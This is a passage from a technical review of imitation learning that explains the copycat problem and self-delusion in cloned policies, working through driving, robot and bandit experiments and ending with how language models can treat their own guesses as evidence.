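The numbers α and λ set the weight of each part. The last term is an information bottleneck, which penalises every detail the encoder passes on and so helps to filter out useless ones.

With this method, the reward rose from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d. On Hopper it rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. On the humanoid it rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963. DAgger still did better on all six tasks with enough queries to the expert.

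Held-out error can be very misleading. On Hopper, a version without the bottleneck had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning in predicting the expert's next action, but it earned more than twice the reward. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when they used the method with camera images.

In 2023, Seo and colleagues proposed a related method, past action leakage regularization. It adds a penalty to the training loss to reduce the policy's reliance on information about past actions that leaks into its representation. Zhou and colleagues say the method is meant to prevent the policy from overfitting to this information.

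### Giving more weight to moments of change

Copying scores well because moments of change are rare, so another remedy is to give them more weight in training. Wen and colleagues (2021) first train a small network to predict each expert action from the earlier actions alone. Its error is large when the driver reacts to something new, such as a light turning green. They then train the policy by ordinary cloning, but give more weight to the frames where that error was large. In the opening example, if each change counted ten times as much as any other frame, the weighted error of copying would rise from 5 to about 34 per cent.

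The test ran in CARLA on the hardest version of NoCrash, which has the most traffic. All the policies already used speed prediction and demonstrations with added noise. The table gives the percentage of episodes completed, with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Policy | With speed | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Image history | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| History, extra weight on changes | 43.4 | 36.8 |
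| History, adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 |
| History, parts randomly removed in training | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| History, DAgger with 120,000 expert queries | 35.2 | 28.3 |

When the policies received the speed, adding a history made driving worse, and the extra weight only brought it back to about the level without a history. The current image and the speed probably contained nearly all the information needed to drive in these tests. Policies that did not receive the speed had to estimate it from the history, and the extra weight improved their driving.

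If the weights are too steep, ordinary frames count for so little that the car sometimes fails to stay in its lane. A wrongly labelled frame is also hard to predict from earlier actions, so the method could give a lot of weight to mistakes in the data. Lee tried a similar weighting on the drone after three rounds of DAgger. The drone completed 15.6 per cent of missions, no better than after the first round, and still copied its last command.

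### Training a policy to recall its past actions

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang et al., 2025) found that some newer policies may have the opposite problem. The researchers compared how well the previous action predicts the next one in a policy's rollouts and in the expert's demonstrations. The actions of older policies, which predict a single best action, were more predictable than the expert's, as in the copycat problem. The actions of diffusion policies were far less predictable, even when their input included a long history.

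Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of their past actions, so they train the policies to predict past actions as well as future ones. At each decision, the robot can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose predicted past actions best match those it took.

In two simulated tasks that required memory, this raised success from below 30 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. On four tasks with real robots, such as moving exactly two scoops, average success was 70 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for policies with no history.

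This addresses a different fault from the adversarial method, which removes information about past actions, so the two don't contradict each other. Another possible reason diffusion policies are hard to predict is that a policy picking at random between several good ways of doing a task may switch between them partway through, whether or not it uses its history well.

Later results are mixed. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) used past-action prediction in all its basic policies, but they didn't always do well with long histories. Torne and colleagues had also trained the image encoder on short histories and then frozen it to save computing, and the 2026 paper found that some of the benefit came from this. But when Mark and colleagues froze the encoder on their task of entering a code on buttons, the score fell from 55.5 to 43.5 per cent. The two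 studies used different tasks and networks, which may explain the disagreement.

### Too many possible histories

Mark and colleagues also used the button task to study action chunking. They trained policies to predict chunks of 10 or 50 actions, then tested how well the number of buttons pressed so far could be predicted from the policies' internal features. These predictions were good for both chunk sizes on new expert recordings. On the policies' own rollouts, they were 7.2 times worse with chunks of 10 but only 2.9 times worse with chunks of 50.

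The policy trained on long chunks also entered the code more accurately, even when it carried out only 10 actions before observing again. The benefit must therefore have come largely from training, not just from observing less often. This is probably because repeating the last action is a good guess for the next moment but a poor one for a whole second later, so copying helps less when the policy has to predict long chunks.

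Long chunks didn't close the gap completely. In the experiment described earlier, training the network to count the button presses made things worse. On the policy's own rollouts, the network counted correctly 18 per cent of the time, close to the 14 per cent expected from guessing among the seven possible counts.

The researchers blame the demonstrations' poor coverage of possible histories, because the number of these grows exponentially with their length. If each moment could go in three ways, there would be 243 possible histories of five moments and 59,049 of ten. Demonstrations by skilled people contain very few of these, and hardly any with the kinds of mistakes the robot makes. In this view, penalties and extra prediction tasks give uneven results because they change the training loss without adding histories.

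Their remedy, Big Picture Policies, gives the policy only the current observation and past images of key moments. A robot that has to put two spoons of sugar in a coffee may miss several times, but all that matters later is how many spoonfuls went in. The system picks out the images as follows:

1. For each task, a person writes a yes-or-no question about an important event, such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug.
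2. About once a second, a vision-language model answers the question from the current and previous camera images.
3. Each time the answer changes from no to yes, the system saves that image as a keyframe.

The model takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training the policy doesn't receive keyframes from the last three seconds either.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks with a real two-armed robot. The robot had to find keys in a set of drawers, move two handfuls of marshmallows, swap mugs in a coffee machine, and take apart and rebuild a stack of puzzle pieces. The table gives success rates in per cent, except for the puzzle, where it gives the average share completed.

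| Task | Keyframes | Full history, past-action prediction | Full history | Current observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawers | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Marshmallows | 65.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Mugs | 60.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Puzzle | 56.0 | 52.0 | 21.0 | 6.5 |

Past-action prediction helped with the mugs and the puzzle, where the robot's movements show how far it has got. It did little for the other two tasks. A robot arm pulls away from a drawer the same way whether the drawer was empty or the robot failed to grasp the keys, so the policy can't work out what to do next by remembering the movement.

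Keyframes clearly worked better than full histories, but this doesn't prove that coverage was the whole problem, because keyframes also hide most of the recent movement that a policy needs to work out and copy its last action. A test with more data is better evidence for the coverage explanation. The main comparison on the mug task used 200 of the 900 demonstrations. When the researchers added more, the full-history policy got worse at first but eventually caught up with the keyframe policy.

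The harm from a policy's history doesn't always come from the history's content. *MOON* (2026) studies inertia in vision-and-language navigation, where an agent follows directions given in words. The agent's past images make it slow to change course after it has gone wrong. Most of this harm remained when the researchers replaced those images with copies of the current one or with noise, so the agent can't have been relying mainly on what the old images showed. However, a history of copies or noise is also unfamiliar to the agent and may do harm of its own. MOON leaves the policy unchanged and clears its history when an alarm signals that the agent may be off course.

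### When the copied action is part of the answer

Coverage can't solve the form of the problem that affects the small network Guo and colleagues trained to correct a robot's base model. Suppose the base model would turn a joint to 30 degrees and the person turns it to 33, so the right correction is 3. If the base model had chosen 20 in the same scene, the right correction would have been 13. When the small network receives the base model's action as an input, it can get both right with the rule "33 minus the base action". Adding this correction to the base action cancels the base action out, so the network has to learn the person's whole action, 33, from the images.

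In the opening example, copying gives the wrong action in frames where the driver changes action, so recordings with more varied changes make copying less effective. But subtracting the base action is right in every recording, because the correct answer is defined by that subtraction. Guo and colleagues therefore write that no amount of data removes the shortcut. Even with enough data to imitate the person well, nothing would lead the small network to build on what the base model already does well.

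The two conclusions apply to different situations. More varied histories help when copying gives wrong answers that the training data can reveal, as in the work by Mark and colleagues. When the copied value is itself part of the training target, engineers have to change the input. Guo and colleagues give their network the images, the robot's position and only the size of the base model's movement. They tested this on a real robot arm that had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip. With two hours of human corrections, success rose from 10 to 53 per cent over 30 trials. Retraining the base model with two hours of human work raised it only to 20 per cent.

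This solution probably works only because the added network is small. The base model chooses its action largely from the same images and position, so a powerful enough network could infer that action and cancel it. The policies that Wen and colleagues studied similarly inferred past actions that weren't in their input.

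## An imitator that takes its own choice as evidence: self-delusion

A policy with the copycat problem repeats its last action even though its input contains everything it needs to choose a better one. An imitator can also keep repeating an action because its input lacks something the expert knew. The cloned car on the icy morning did not have the forecast in its input, and it treated its own speed as evidence of a clear road.

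Ortega and Braun first pointed out this error in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009; conference version 2010). They illustrate it with a statistician who fits a model to real data and then uses the model to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to the real data, because the simulated data only reflect the model's assumptions. An imitator's actions are also samples from its own model, but a cloned policy that receives them as input treats them like the expert's actions.

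### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. Recordings of the expert's play show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened.

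In 1,000 recordings, the expert opens each box about 500 times and finds the prize every time. A model that fits these recordings perfectly gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

so P(prize | a = 1) is also 1. The ones and zeros in this formula are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. As long as the expert opens the boxes, the model's predictions are correct.

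Now let the model choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. That choice becomes part of its input, and it again predicts the prize with certainty, although half the time it will find the frog. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The model chose without knowing θ, so it had the same probability q of picking box 1 wherever the prize was, and q cancels:

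P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½.

Box 1 contains the prize if θ = 1 and the frog if θ = 2, so

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The false belief does no harm here because the game ends after one choice. It would matter if the imitator could pay a small fee to look inside its box before committing to it, because the false belief would lead it not to look. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the similar example of a stock trader who always profits because of private information. A model trained on the trader's record can only guess whether to buy or sell, but it predicts a profit either way.

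If the imitator can see where the prize is, the problem disappears. Its action then adds no information about θ, so conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect little self-delusion in tasks where the observations quickly reveal what the expert knew.

The correct answer also depends on which event causes which. Suppose the player chooses first and an assistant then puts the prize in the chosen box. The recordings would look the same, with each box chosen half the time and a prize every time. But now the choice determines where the prize is, so P(prize | do(a)) is 1.

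### Growing more confident with every failure

In a bandit task, named after the slot machine, a player repeatedly pulls one of several arms, each with its own probability of paying out. Ortega and colleagues use a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The imitator sees the pulls and the payouts but doesn't know which arm is best.

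Suppose the first pull is of arm 3 and pays nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best depends on who pulled it. The table shows what to expect in 1,000 runs by the expert and 1,000 by an imitator that picks its first arm at random.

| | Expert's runs | Imitator's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with arm 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Begin with arm 3, which is best | 120 | 40 |
| Begin with arm 3, which pays nothing | 90 | 130 |
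| Begin with arm 3, which is best but pays nothing | 30 | 10 |
| Chance that arm 3 is best after this failure | 1/3 | 1/13 |

A cloned policy learns from the expert's runs but then acts in its own. Before the first pull, arm 3 had one chance in five of being the best. A failed pull by the imitator should lower that chance. In the expert's runs, however, the chance is higher after a failed pull, because the expert's decision to pull the arm is stronger evidence than the failure. The gap between the two probabilities grows if the failures continue.

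| Failed pulls of arm 3 | Belief in arm 3, conditioning | Belief in arm 3, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/37 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/109 |

Both columns come from Bayes' rule. Let a_i be the i-th pull and o_i its result. The belief in each possible value of θ is proportional to

conditioning: P(θ) × Π P(a_i | θ) × P(o_i | θ, a_i)

intervening: P(θ) × Π P(o_i | θ, a_i),

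where Π means the product over all pulls so far. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a_i | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have made that pull. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1), while a failure is three times less likely on the best arm (0.25 against 0.75). Each failed pull therefore multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 6 × 1/3 = 2 under conditioning, and by 1/3 under intervening. After n failures the beliefs are 2^n / (2^n + 4) and 1 / (1 + 4 × 3^n).

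Both formulas still include the past action, in the term P(o_i | θ, a_i). The imitator can't learn from a failure unless it knows which arm failed, so removing past actions from its input would make the task impossible.

Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each imitator. In one run, the conditioning imitator pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although that arm gave a reward only about a quarter of the time. In the last five pulls of each run, the conditioning imitator chose the best arm 5 times out of 15 and the intervening imitator 14 times out of 15. Three runs are a small sample, but the results are consistent with the arithmetic.

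Choosing a goal can cause the same error. Some systems learn from recordings labelled with their outcomes, then act by predicting what the expert did in runs that turned out well. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the outcome is also an action. Most recorded drivers who arrived early did so on clear mornings, so a policy asked to arrive early would drive as if the road were clear.

### The interventional policy

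An imitator with the correct belief can choose its next action by averaging over what an expert would do for each value of θ:

π_int(a) = Σ P(θ | do(past actions), past observations) × P(a | θ), summed over θ.

This is the interventional policy. After three failed pulls of arm 3, an imitator following it has about a 10 per cent chance of pulling that arm again, compared with 43 per cent for the conditioning imitator. A simple way to follow the policy is to draw one value of θ at random from the current belief, act as an expert would for that value, and draw again after the next observation.

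That procedure is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. People often use it as a rule of thumb because it occasionally tries uncertain options but settles on good ones. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference*, argue that it has a deeper justification because it follows from combining uncertainty about which policy is right with the rules for interventions.

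In their first paper, Ortega and Braun tested the idea on two possible worlds. In each world, the appropriate policy chose one of two actions 90 per cent of the time, and the world produced the matching one of two signals 60 per cent of the time. An agent that updated on its own actions sometimes settled on the false world, while an agent that updated only on the signals always settled on the true one.

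The interventional policy isn't the best possible policy, so some loss can remain even when the imitator's beliefs are right. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, stress that their rule solves a different problem from planning for the highest expected reward. Vuorio and colleagues add that the policy may not identify the hidden variable as fast as possible, since that can require deliberate exploration.

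### How reliable the feedback has to be

Conditioning doesn't always lead to latching. If the feedback is reliable enough, it outweighs the false evidence from the imitator's own actions. Swamy and colleagues tested when latching occurs in a bandit with K = 5 arms. Their expert pulls a wrong arm with probability ε_exp, and the feedback on whether a pull was correct is flipped with probability ε_obs. For many combinations of these probabilities, they ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls and checked whether the imitator made more mistakes than the expert.

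The imitator that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert in every setting except ε_obs = 0.5, where the feedback carries no information, so no method can succeed. The conditioning imitator matched the expert in some settings and failed completely in others, with a sharp boundary between them. In one failing setting, it kept pulling whichever arm it had tried first, so even after 2,000 pulls it was right in only a fifth of the trials.

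We can work out roughly where the boundary lies by comparing the two kinds of evidence. Let A be how many times more likely the expert is to pull an arm if it is the best one, and B how many times more likely negative feedback is on a wrong arm than on the best one:

A = (K − 1)(1 − ε_exp) / ε_exp

B = (1 − ε_obs) / ε_obs.

Suppose that the imitator is already almost sure of a wrong arm. It pulls that arm with probability p = 1 − ε_exp and each of the others with probability q = ε_exp / (K − 1), so A = p/q. With feedback that is right more often than not, the log-odds of the wrong arm against the best one change on average by

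(p − q) log A − (p + q)(1 − 2ε_obs) log B

per pull. The first term is the false evidence from the imitator's own actions and the second is the real evidence from the feedback. Since (p − q)/(p + q) equals (A − 1)/(A + 1), and 1 − 2ε_obs equals (B − 1)/(B + 1), the total is positive exactly when A > B. A wrong belief then sustains itself.

In the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, A is 6 and B is 3, so the imitator can latch. To prevent this with the same expert, the feedback would have to be right more than six times out of seven. If the expert instead pulls the best of five arms 90 per cent of the time, A is 36, and the feedback would have to be right more than 97 per cent of the time. A more consistent expert is more dangerous to clone because its choices reveal more about what it knows.

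The rule also explains why the boundary is sharp. If the odds of a wrong arm grow by an average of 1 per cent per pull, they grow more than 400-million-fold over 2,000 pulls, but if they shrink by 1 per cent per pull, they become negligible. A small change in either error rate can determine whether the odds grow or shrink.

Vuorio and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how random the expert and the payouts were. The conditioning policy matched the expert only when the expert was more random than the environment.

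The imitators in these comparisons were exact calculations. To test whether a trained network makes the same mistake, Vuorio and colleagues cloned the bandit expert with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, and supplied new demonstrations throughout training. The network closely matched the conditioning policy on both the expert's runs and its own. It performed much worse than the expert, even though it had learned what the demonstrations could teach it.

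### Labels from an expert who knows

Ortega and colleagues propose to fix self-delusion by training the imitator on its own histories, with labels from an expert who knows the hidden variable. They call this counterfactual teaching because the expert names the action it would have taken, without taking it.

1. Draw a value of θ at random and show it to the expert but not to the imitator.
2. Have the imitator give a probability for each action, then pick one at random with those probabilities and carry it out.
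3. Ask the expert what it would have done at this point. The loss is −log of the probability that the imitator gave to that action.
4. Discard the expert's answer and let the environment respond to the imitator's action.
5. Add the imitator's action and the response to the history, and repeat from step 2.

The imitator's column in the table of 1,000 runs shows why this works. Arm 3 is the best arm in only 10 of the 130 runs that begin with a failed pull of arm 3. The expert knows the best arm in each of the 130 runs and labels the next step, so a network that fits the labels will act as if arm 3 had a 1/13 chance of being the best, without being given a causal formula. In general, the imitator's probability of choosing an action doesn't depend on θ, so it cancels from Bayes' rule, as q did for the boxes.

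DAgger collects labels in almost the same way, and Ortega and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. But Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to correct drift, not to deal with hidden variables.

DAgger also keeps the expert's original recordings in its dataset, and in those recordings the actions are evidence of θ. If the dataset combines the two columns of the table, arm 3 is the best arm in 40 of the 220 runs that begin with a failed pull of arm 3, or 18 per cent instead of 8. A network trained on this mixture would still treat its own actions as evidence of θ to some extent. The error shrinks as later rounds add more of the imitator's histories, and in practice it seems to do little harm. In three simulated control tasks, Vuorio and colleagues found that DAgger quickly approached the performance of an imitator with access to the hidden variable.

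A related method trains a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the best action from a record of earlier interactions with the same task. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under some conditions, the resulting policy is equivalent to posterior sampling, a generalisation of Thompson sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains that the network behaves as if it assigned a probability to each possible task, drew one task according to those probabilities and followed the best policy for it.

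The player who produced the record doesn't have to be good at the task. According to *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), a weak player's histories also lead to Thompson sampling, although training may take fewer examples with a strong player's. But the argument about cancelling probabilities only holds if the player didn't know the hidden variable. If it did, its choices would again be evidence, and the network would learn to rely on them.

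### Practice without an expert

Counterfactual teaching requires an expert who can answer questions during training. Without one, the imitator can still learn from the effects of its actions if it can practise in the environment.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the recordings to infer what reward the expert was pursuing, then trains the imitator to earn that reward in its own rollouts. GAIL, a method of this kind, compares the imitator's rollouts with the expert's, which can expose latching. In the five-armed bandit, the expert's pulls produce a reward 55 per cent of the time, but those of an imitator latched onto a wrong arm do so only 30 per cent of the time.

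Swamy and colleagues proved that both this approach and DAgger-style training can match the expert's average reward over a long enough run, if the history eventually contains enough information about the hidden variable and training brings the imitator's behaviour into line with the expert's. For DAgger-style training, the imitator must also be able to recover from its early mistakes. Errors the imitator makes before it has this information then matter less and less to the average.

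In practice, GAIL did much worse. Vuorio and colleagues found that it beat ordinary cloning on only one of their three control tasks, even with four times as much data per training step as the other methods. It also failed on the bandit, because a policy that always makes the same choice can get the highest score from GAIL's learned reward, whereas the expert chooses partly at random. These results suggest the guarantee is hard to achieve, but they come from one implementation and so don't contradict the theory.

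Vuorio and colleagues instead separate learning what the hidden variable is from learning what the expert does about it:

1. Run a policy that doesn't know the hidden variable, such as the current imitator, and record what happens.
2. Train an inference network to summarise each run in a few numbers, and a second network to predict the next observation from those numbers, the current situation and the action.
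3. Apply the inference network to the expert's recordings, and clone the expert with the summary as an extra input.
4. In use, update the summary after every observation and choose each action accordingly.

The exploring policy acts without knowing the hidden variable, so its actions give no information about it. The inference network can therefore learn about the variable only from how the environment responds. In the bandit, this method closely matched the interventional policy.

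The control tasks were harder. In one, a lunar lander's left and right engine controls might be swapped. In another, a simulated running figure had to reach an unknown speed, with a noisy signal showing whether it was too fast or too slow. In the third, a four-legged figure had to find a goal from noisy measurements of its direction and distance. The method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third, without querying the expert.

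The method assumes that the hidden variable stays the same throughout a run, so it doesn't directly apply to a road with patches of ice. It also doesn't fix drift, because it adds no examples of how the expert would recover.

The imitator can also learn from its own runs without any new information about the expert. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. A player flips one switch per turn until the switches match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. After setting the last switches, the model predicted success, as if it had known the code too.

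The researchers then trained the model further on its own games, with the unsuccessful ones marked as failures. Their measure of delusion, the KL divergence between the predicted and the true chance that the lock was open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model no longer predicted that the lock would open, but its share of correct solutions rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained without expert games solved 0.05 per cent, so the demonstrations were still valuable for learning the fixed part of the code.

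### Why recordings are usually not enough

All of these remedies use an expert who answers questions, an environment to practise in, or both. Recordings can't simply replace them. If we tried counterfactual teaching with recordings alone, we might pick a recording in which the expert opened box 1 and found the prize. If the imitator chose box 2 instead, we would need to know what it would have found. Ortega and colleagues point out that we can't continue with another recording that starts with box 2, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. In fact, every recording that starts with box 2 shows a prize.

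More recordings wouldn't help. The recordings would be the same if an assistant put the prize in the chosen box, but then the imitator would be right to expect a prize. No learning method can tell the two versions apart without some assumption about how the recordings arose.

Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings are enough under strong assumptions. They assumed infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, with the hidden variable fixed within each one. They also assumed that every recording shows every action in every situation infinitely often.

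Each recording then contains a complete description of one version of the task. In the bandit, we could count how often each arm paid out and how often the expert pulled it. The imitator can treat each recording as a hypothesis, give more weight to those whose payout rates fit the payouts it has observed, and act as the experts in those recordings did. It follows the interventional policy because its weighting ignores how well its own actions fit each expert's habits.

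These assumptions are plausible for an expert who tries every arm now and then. They fail for the boxes, because the game ends after one choice and the expert never opens the wrong box. Vuorio and colleagues also describe a practical version, which learns a simulator from the recordings and lets an uninformed policy explore in it. This version can only be as good as its simulator, which has little data to learn from where experts never make mistakes.

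Knowing the causal structure can replace some of the data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives a criterion, the imitation backdoor condition, for deciding from a causal graph whether cloning can work. For each action that affects the outcome, the imitator's inputs must block every path through which a hidden cause could connect the action to the outcome. In the box game, the condition fails because the prize's location affects both the expert's choice and the result but isn't among the imitator's inputs.

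In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) also work from recordings alone, but with different assumptions. They distinguish what only the expert knew from noise that nobody knew about. Their example is an airline whose staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events, while ticket prices also depend on operating costs that the staff can't foresee. If the noise is added to the expert's intended action and stops having an influence after a known number of steps, they can use older parts of the history to separate the intention from the noise.

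Shao and colleagues say that their framework includes the setting of Ortega and colleagues, but their method doesn't remove self-delusion. It aims for the average of the expert's intended actions given the recorded history. That average still depends on treating past actions as evidence of what the expert knew, but in a rollout the imitator chose those actions.

### Is this covariate shift?

Swamy et al. treat the failure as covariate shift caused by missing information. An imitator that can't see the hidden variable is bound to make mistakes early. Those mistakes lead to histories that the expert rarely produces, and a policy trained only on the expert's histories does badly on them. Ortega et al. and Vuorio et al. consider self-delusion a separate problem from covariate shift.

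In the table of 1,000 runs, the expert pulls arm 3 again with a probability of 27 per cent after it has failed once. Given the same history in the imitator's runs, an informed expert would choose arm 3 with a probability of only 14 per cent. The input is the same but the right answer has changed, as on the icy road, so this isn't covariate shift in the strict sense.

The reweighting that Spencer and colleagues proposed for covariate shift therefore doesn't help here. If we give ten times the weight to all 90 recordings that begin with a failed pull of arm 3, arm 3 is still the best in a third of them. To correct the proportion, we would have to give less weight to the 30 recordings in which arm 3 is the best, but we can't tell from the recordings which ones those are.

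Swamy and colleagues are right in a broader sense. If the input includes θ, the expert responds to each input in the same way in both sets of runs, and only the mix of inputs differs. Self-delusion is then a covariate shift with one hidden covariate. This view correctly predicts that training on the imitator's own histories will help, because informed labels then come in the right proportions. It also explains why a less consistent expert is safer to clone, because its runs look more like those of an imitator that doesn't know the best arm.

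Some of Swamy and colleagues' evidence, however, concerns compounding errors. Their proof that early mistakes can ruin a cloned policy uses a task where nothing is hidden, but the imitator can fall off a cliff and can't climb back. In the bandit, the imitator can switch arms at any time, so only its belief keeps it on the same arm.

One of their control experiments is also hard to interpret. With 25 recordings of the running figure whose target speed was hidden, cloning did worse when it received a history, while DAgger did not. Vuorio and colleagues trained on unlimited recordings of the same task and found no gap between cloning and DAgger. They suspect the original cloned policy had too little data, which would make its failure ordinary covariate shift. When they made the speed signal wrong some of the time, cloning fell behind even with unlimited data. The rule for the bandit would predict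 this, because noisy feedback gives the imitator's own actions more weight as evidence.

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) uses "covariate shift" in yet another sense. The hidden variable is missing from the recordings but visible to the imitator in use, and its overall distribution changes between the two. Suppose doctors gave drug A in 70 per cent of the records and drug B in the rest, and the records omit each patient's condition. We might infer that A is for condition X if we knew that 70 per cent of those patients had X, but without knowing the mix, the opposite rule, that B is for X, fits the records just as well.

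Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that imitation can then fail catastrophically if the hidden variable affects only the reward. If it affects how situations develop but not the reward, imitation remains possible as long as every condition the imitator meets in use also occurs in the records. The bandit doesn't have this kind of shift, because each arm is the best a fifth of the time in both sets of runs. The two sets differ in how often each arm is the best after a given history.

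Swamy and colleagues also treat self-delusion and the copycat problem as the same, since both produce a policy that repeats itself. They argue that only practice in the environment can reliably prevent this, so they doubt the offline remedies for copying. Their advice is sound for an imitator that lacks information. But the walking figures that Wen and colleagues studied had the information they needed, so recordings with more varied histories could have exposed the shortcut. In the bandit, however, more recordings only make the false inference more precise, and the imitator needs its past actions to interpret the payouts.

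*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* and Shao et al. merge the two problems from the opposite direction, by modeling causal confusion as the effect of a hidden confounder even where the imitator's input is complete. This is a legitimate way to draw the causal graph, but it doesn't show whether more varied recordings could solve the problem.

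## Language models that stand by their own guesses

In the bandit problem, an imitator could pull a wrong arm and take its own pull as evidence that the arm was good. A language model can make the same mistake when it guesses a fact. The guess becomes part of its input, and the model writes the following sentences as if someone had looked the fact up.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps going back to cheeseburgers even after agreeing with the customer that the menu has tacos. People who write about a menu have usually seen it, so when they write "cheeseburgers are on the menu", that is good evidence. The assistant hasn't seen a menu, but its sentence looks the same as one written by someone who has.

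### A formula for words the model wrote

Suppose a conversation consists of a user's question x_1, the model's answer x_2 and the user's reply x_3, and the model now has to write x_4. Let θ be what an informed author would know. The model wrote x_2 without knowing θ, so Ortega and colleagues treat it like the imitator's own pulls in the bandit and make the belief about θ proportional to

P(θ) × P(x_1 | θ) × P(x_3 | θ, x_1, x_2).

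The right prediction for x_4 averages over θ using this belief. A model trained only to predict other people's text also includes the factor P(x_2 | θ, x_1), as if an informed author had written the answer.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". With invented numbers, suppose the author is equally likely to be Maxwell or Jones, and people who name an author are right 95 per cent of the time. The user replies that it was Jones, and users are right three times out of four. If the model counts its own guess as evidence, the odds on Maxwell are 19 to 1 before the reply and 19 to 3 after it, a probability of 86 per cent. Without that false evidence, the odds after the reply are 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent.

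The menu conversation doesn't fit this account neatly, because the assistant also writes that tacos are on the menu, and by the same logic that sentence should count as evidence for tacos. The assistant's first answer can outweigh it only if agreeing with a customer is weaker evidence than an unprompted statement, as it might be in text by polite employees. Ortega and colleagues invented the conversation, so it illustrates the error but is not evidence that real models make it.

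### Ordinary sentences and unfamiliar ones

Exposure bias, the mismatch between real and self-written prefixes, could produce the same conversation. One way to distinguish it from self-delusion is to look at what the model has written so far. If the text is garbled in a way that people never write, the model has had little training on how to continue it, which suggests exposure bias. "The author is Maxwell" is an ordinary sentence, and the model may predict perfectly what people write after such a sentence. Self-delusion is then the more likely explanation, since the model goes wrong because people mostly wrote such sentences when they knew the author.

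A model that fitted human text exactly would have no exposure bias, but it could still suffer from self-delusion. Suppose half of all restaurants serve cheeseburgers and half serve tacos, and every employee describes their restaurant's menu truthfully. If a perfect model of the employees' text had no information about a restaurant, it would answer "cheeseburgers" half the time and then continue as an employee of a burger restaurant would. Its answers would have the same distribution as the employees' answers, but half of them would be wrong about the restaurant in question. Training on more text from other restaurants wouldn't reduce these errors.

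In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu argues that researchers usually equate these delusions with exposure bias, but that exposure bias doesn't explain their nature. She attributes them to confounding, because what follows a text that people wrote differs from what follows the same text when the model wrote it. Her example is an expert who calls the fire brigade only when there is a fire, so every recorded call ends with a fire being put out. An imitator that calls at random predicts the same result and keeps calling, although nothing is burning.

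That example supports her case, but another one doesn't. When asked for a reading list, ChatGPT attributed Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Esanu treats the theme of the list as a hidden common cause of authors and titles. But the user has stated the theme, and a book's author doesn't change between conversations. A model that had fitted its training text exactly would have named Kripke, so the error looks like a gap in what the model learned. Esanu also compares teacher forcing to a remedy, although it is the usual training method and shows the model only other people's words.

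*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "delusion" for any false belief held with great certainty, so readers can't infer the cause from the word either.

### What a model can learn from its own words

A model can't avoid self-delusion by generating each word independently of everything it has written. In Huszár's example of "salt lake" and "hong kong", such a model would follow "salt" with "kong" half the time.

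Here the word the model wrote is good evidence, because writing "salt" decides which of the two phrases the text contains. The box game worked the same way when an assistant put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen. In contrast, writing "cheeseburgers" decides what the sentence is about but doesn't change anything in the kitchen.

When a model guesses and writes "The author is Maxwell", it should use those words to keep the grammar and subject of its next words consistent, but they shouldn't make it more confident that Maxwell wrote the paper. It could coherently continue with "I'm only guessing, though". But informed authors rarely have a reason to write that, so a model trained on their text gives it a low probability.

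Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word from someone else and the same word from the model as two different symbols. With a vocabulary of two words, there would then be 64 possible three-word histories instead of 8, and training would have to cover all of them with the right kind of label.

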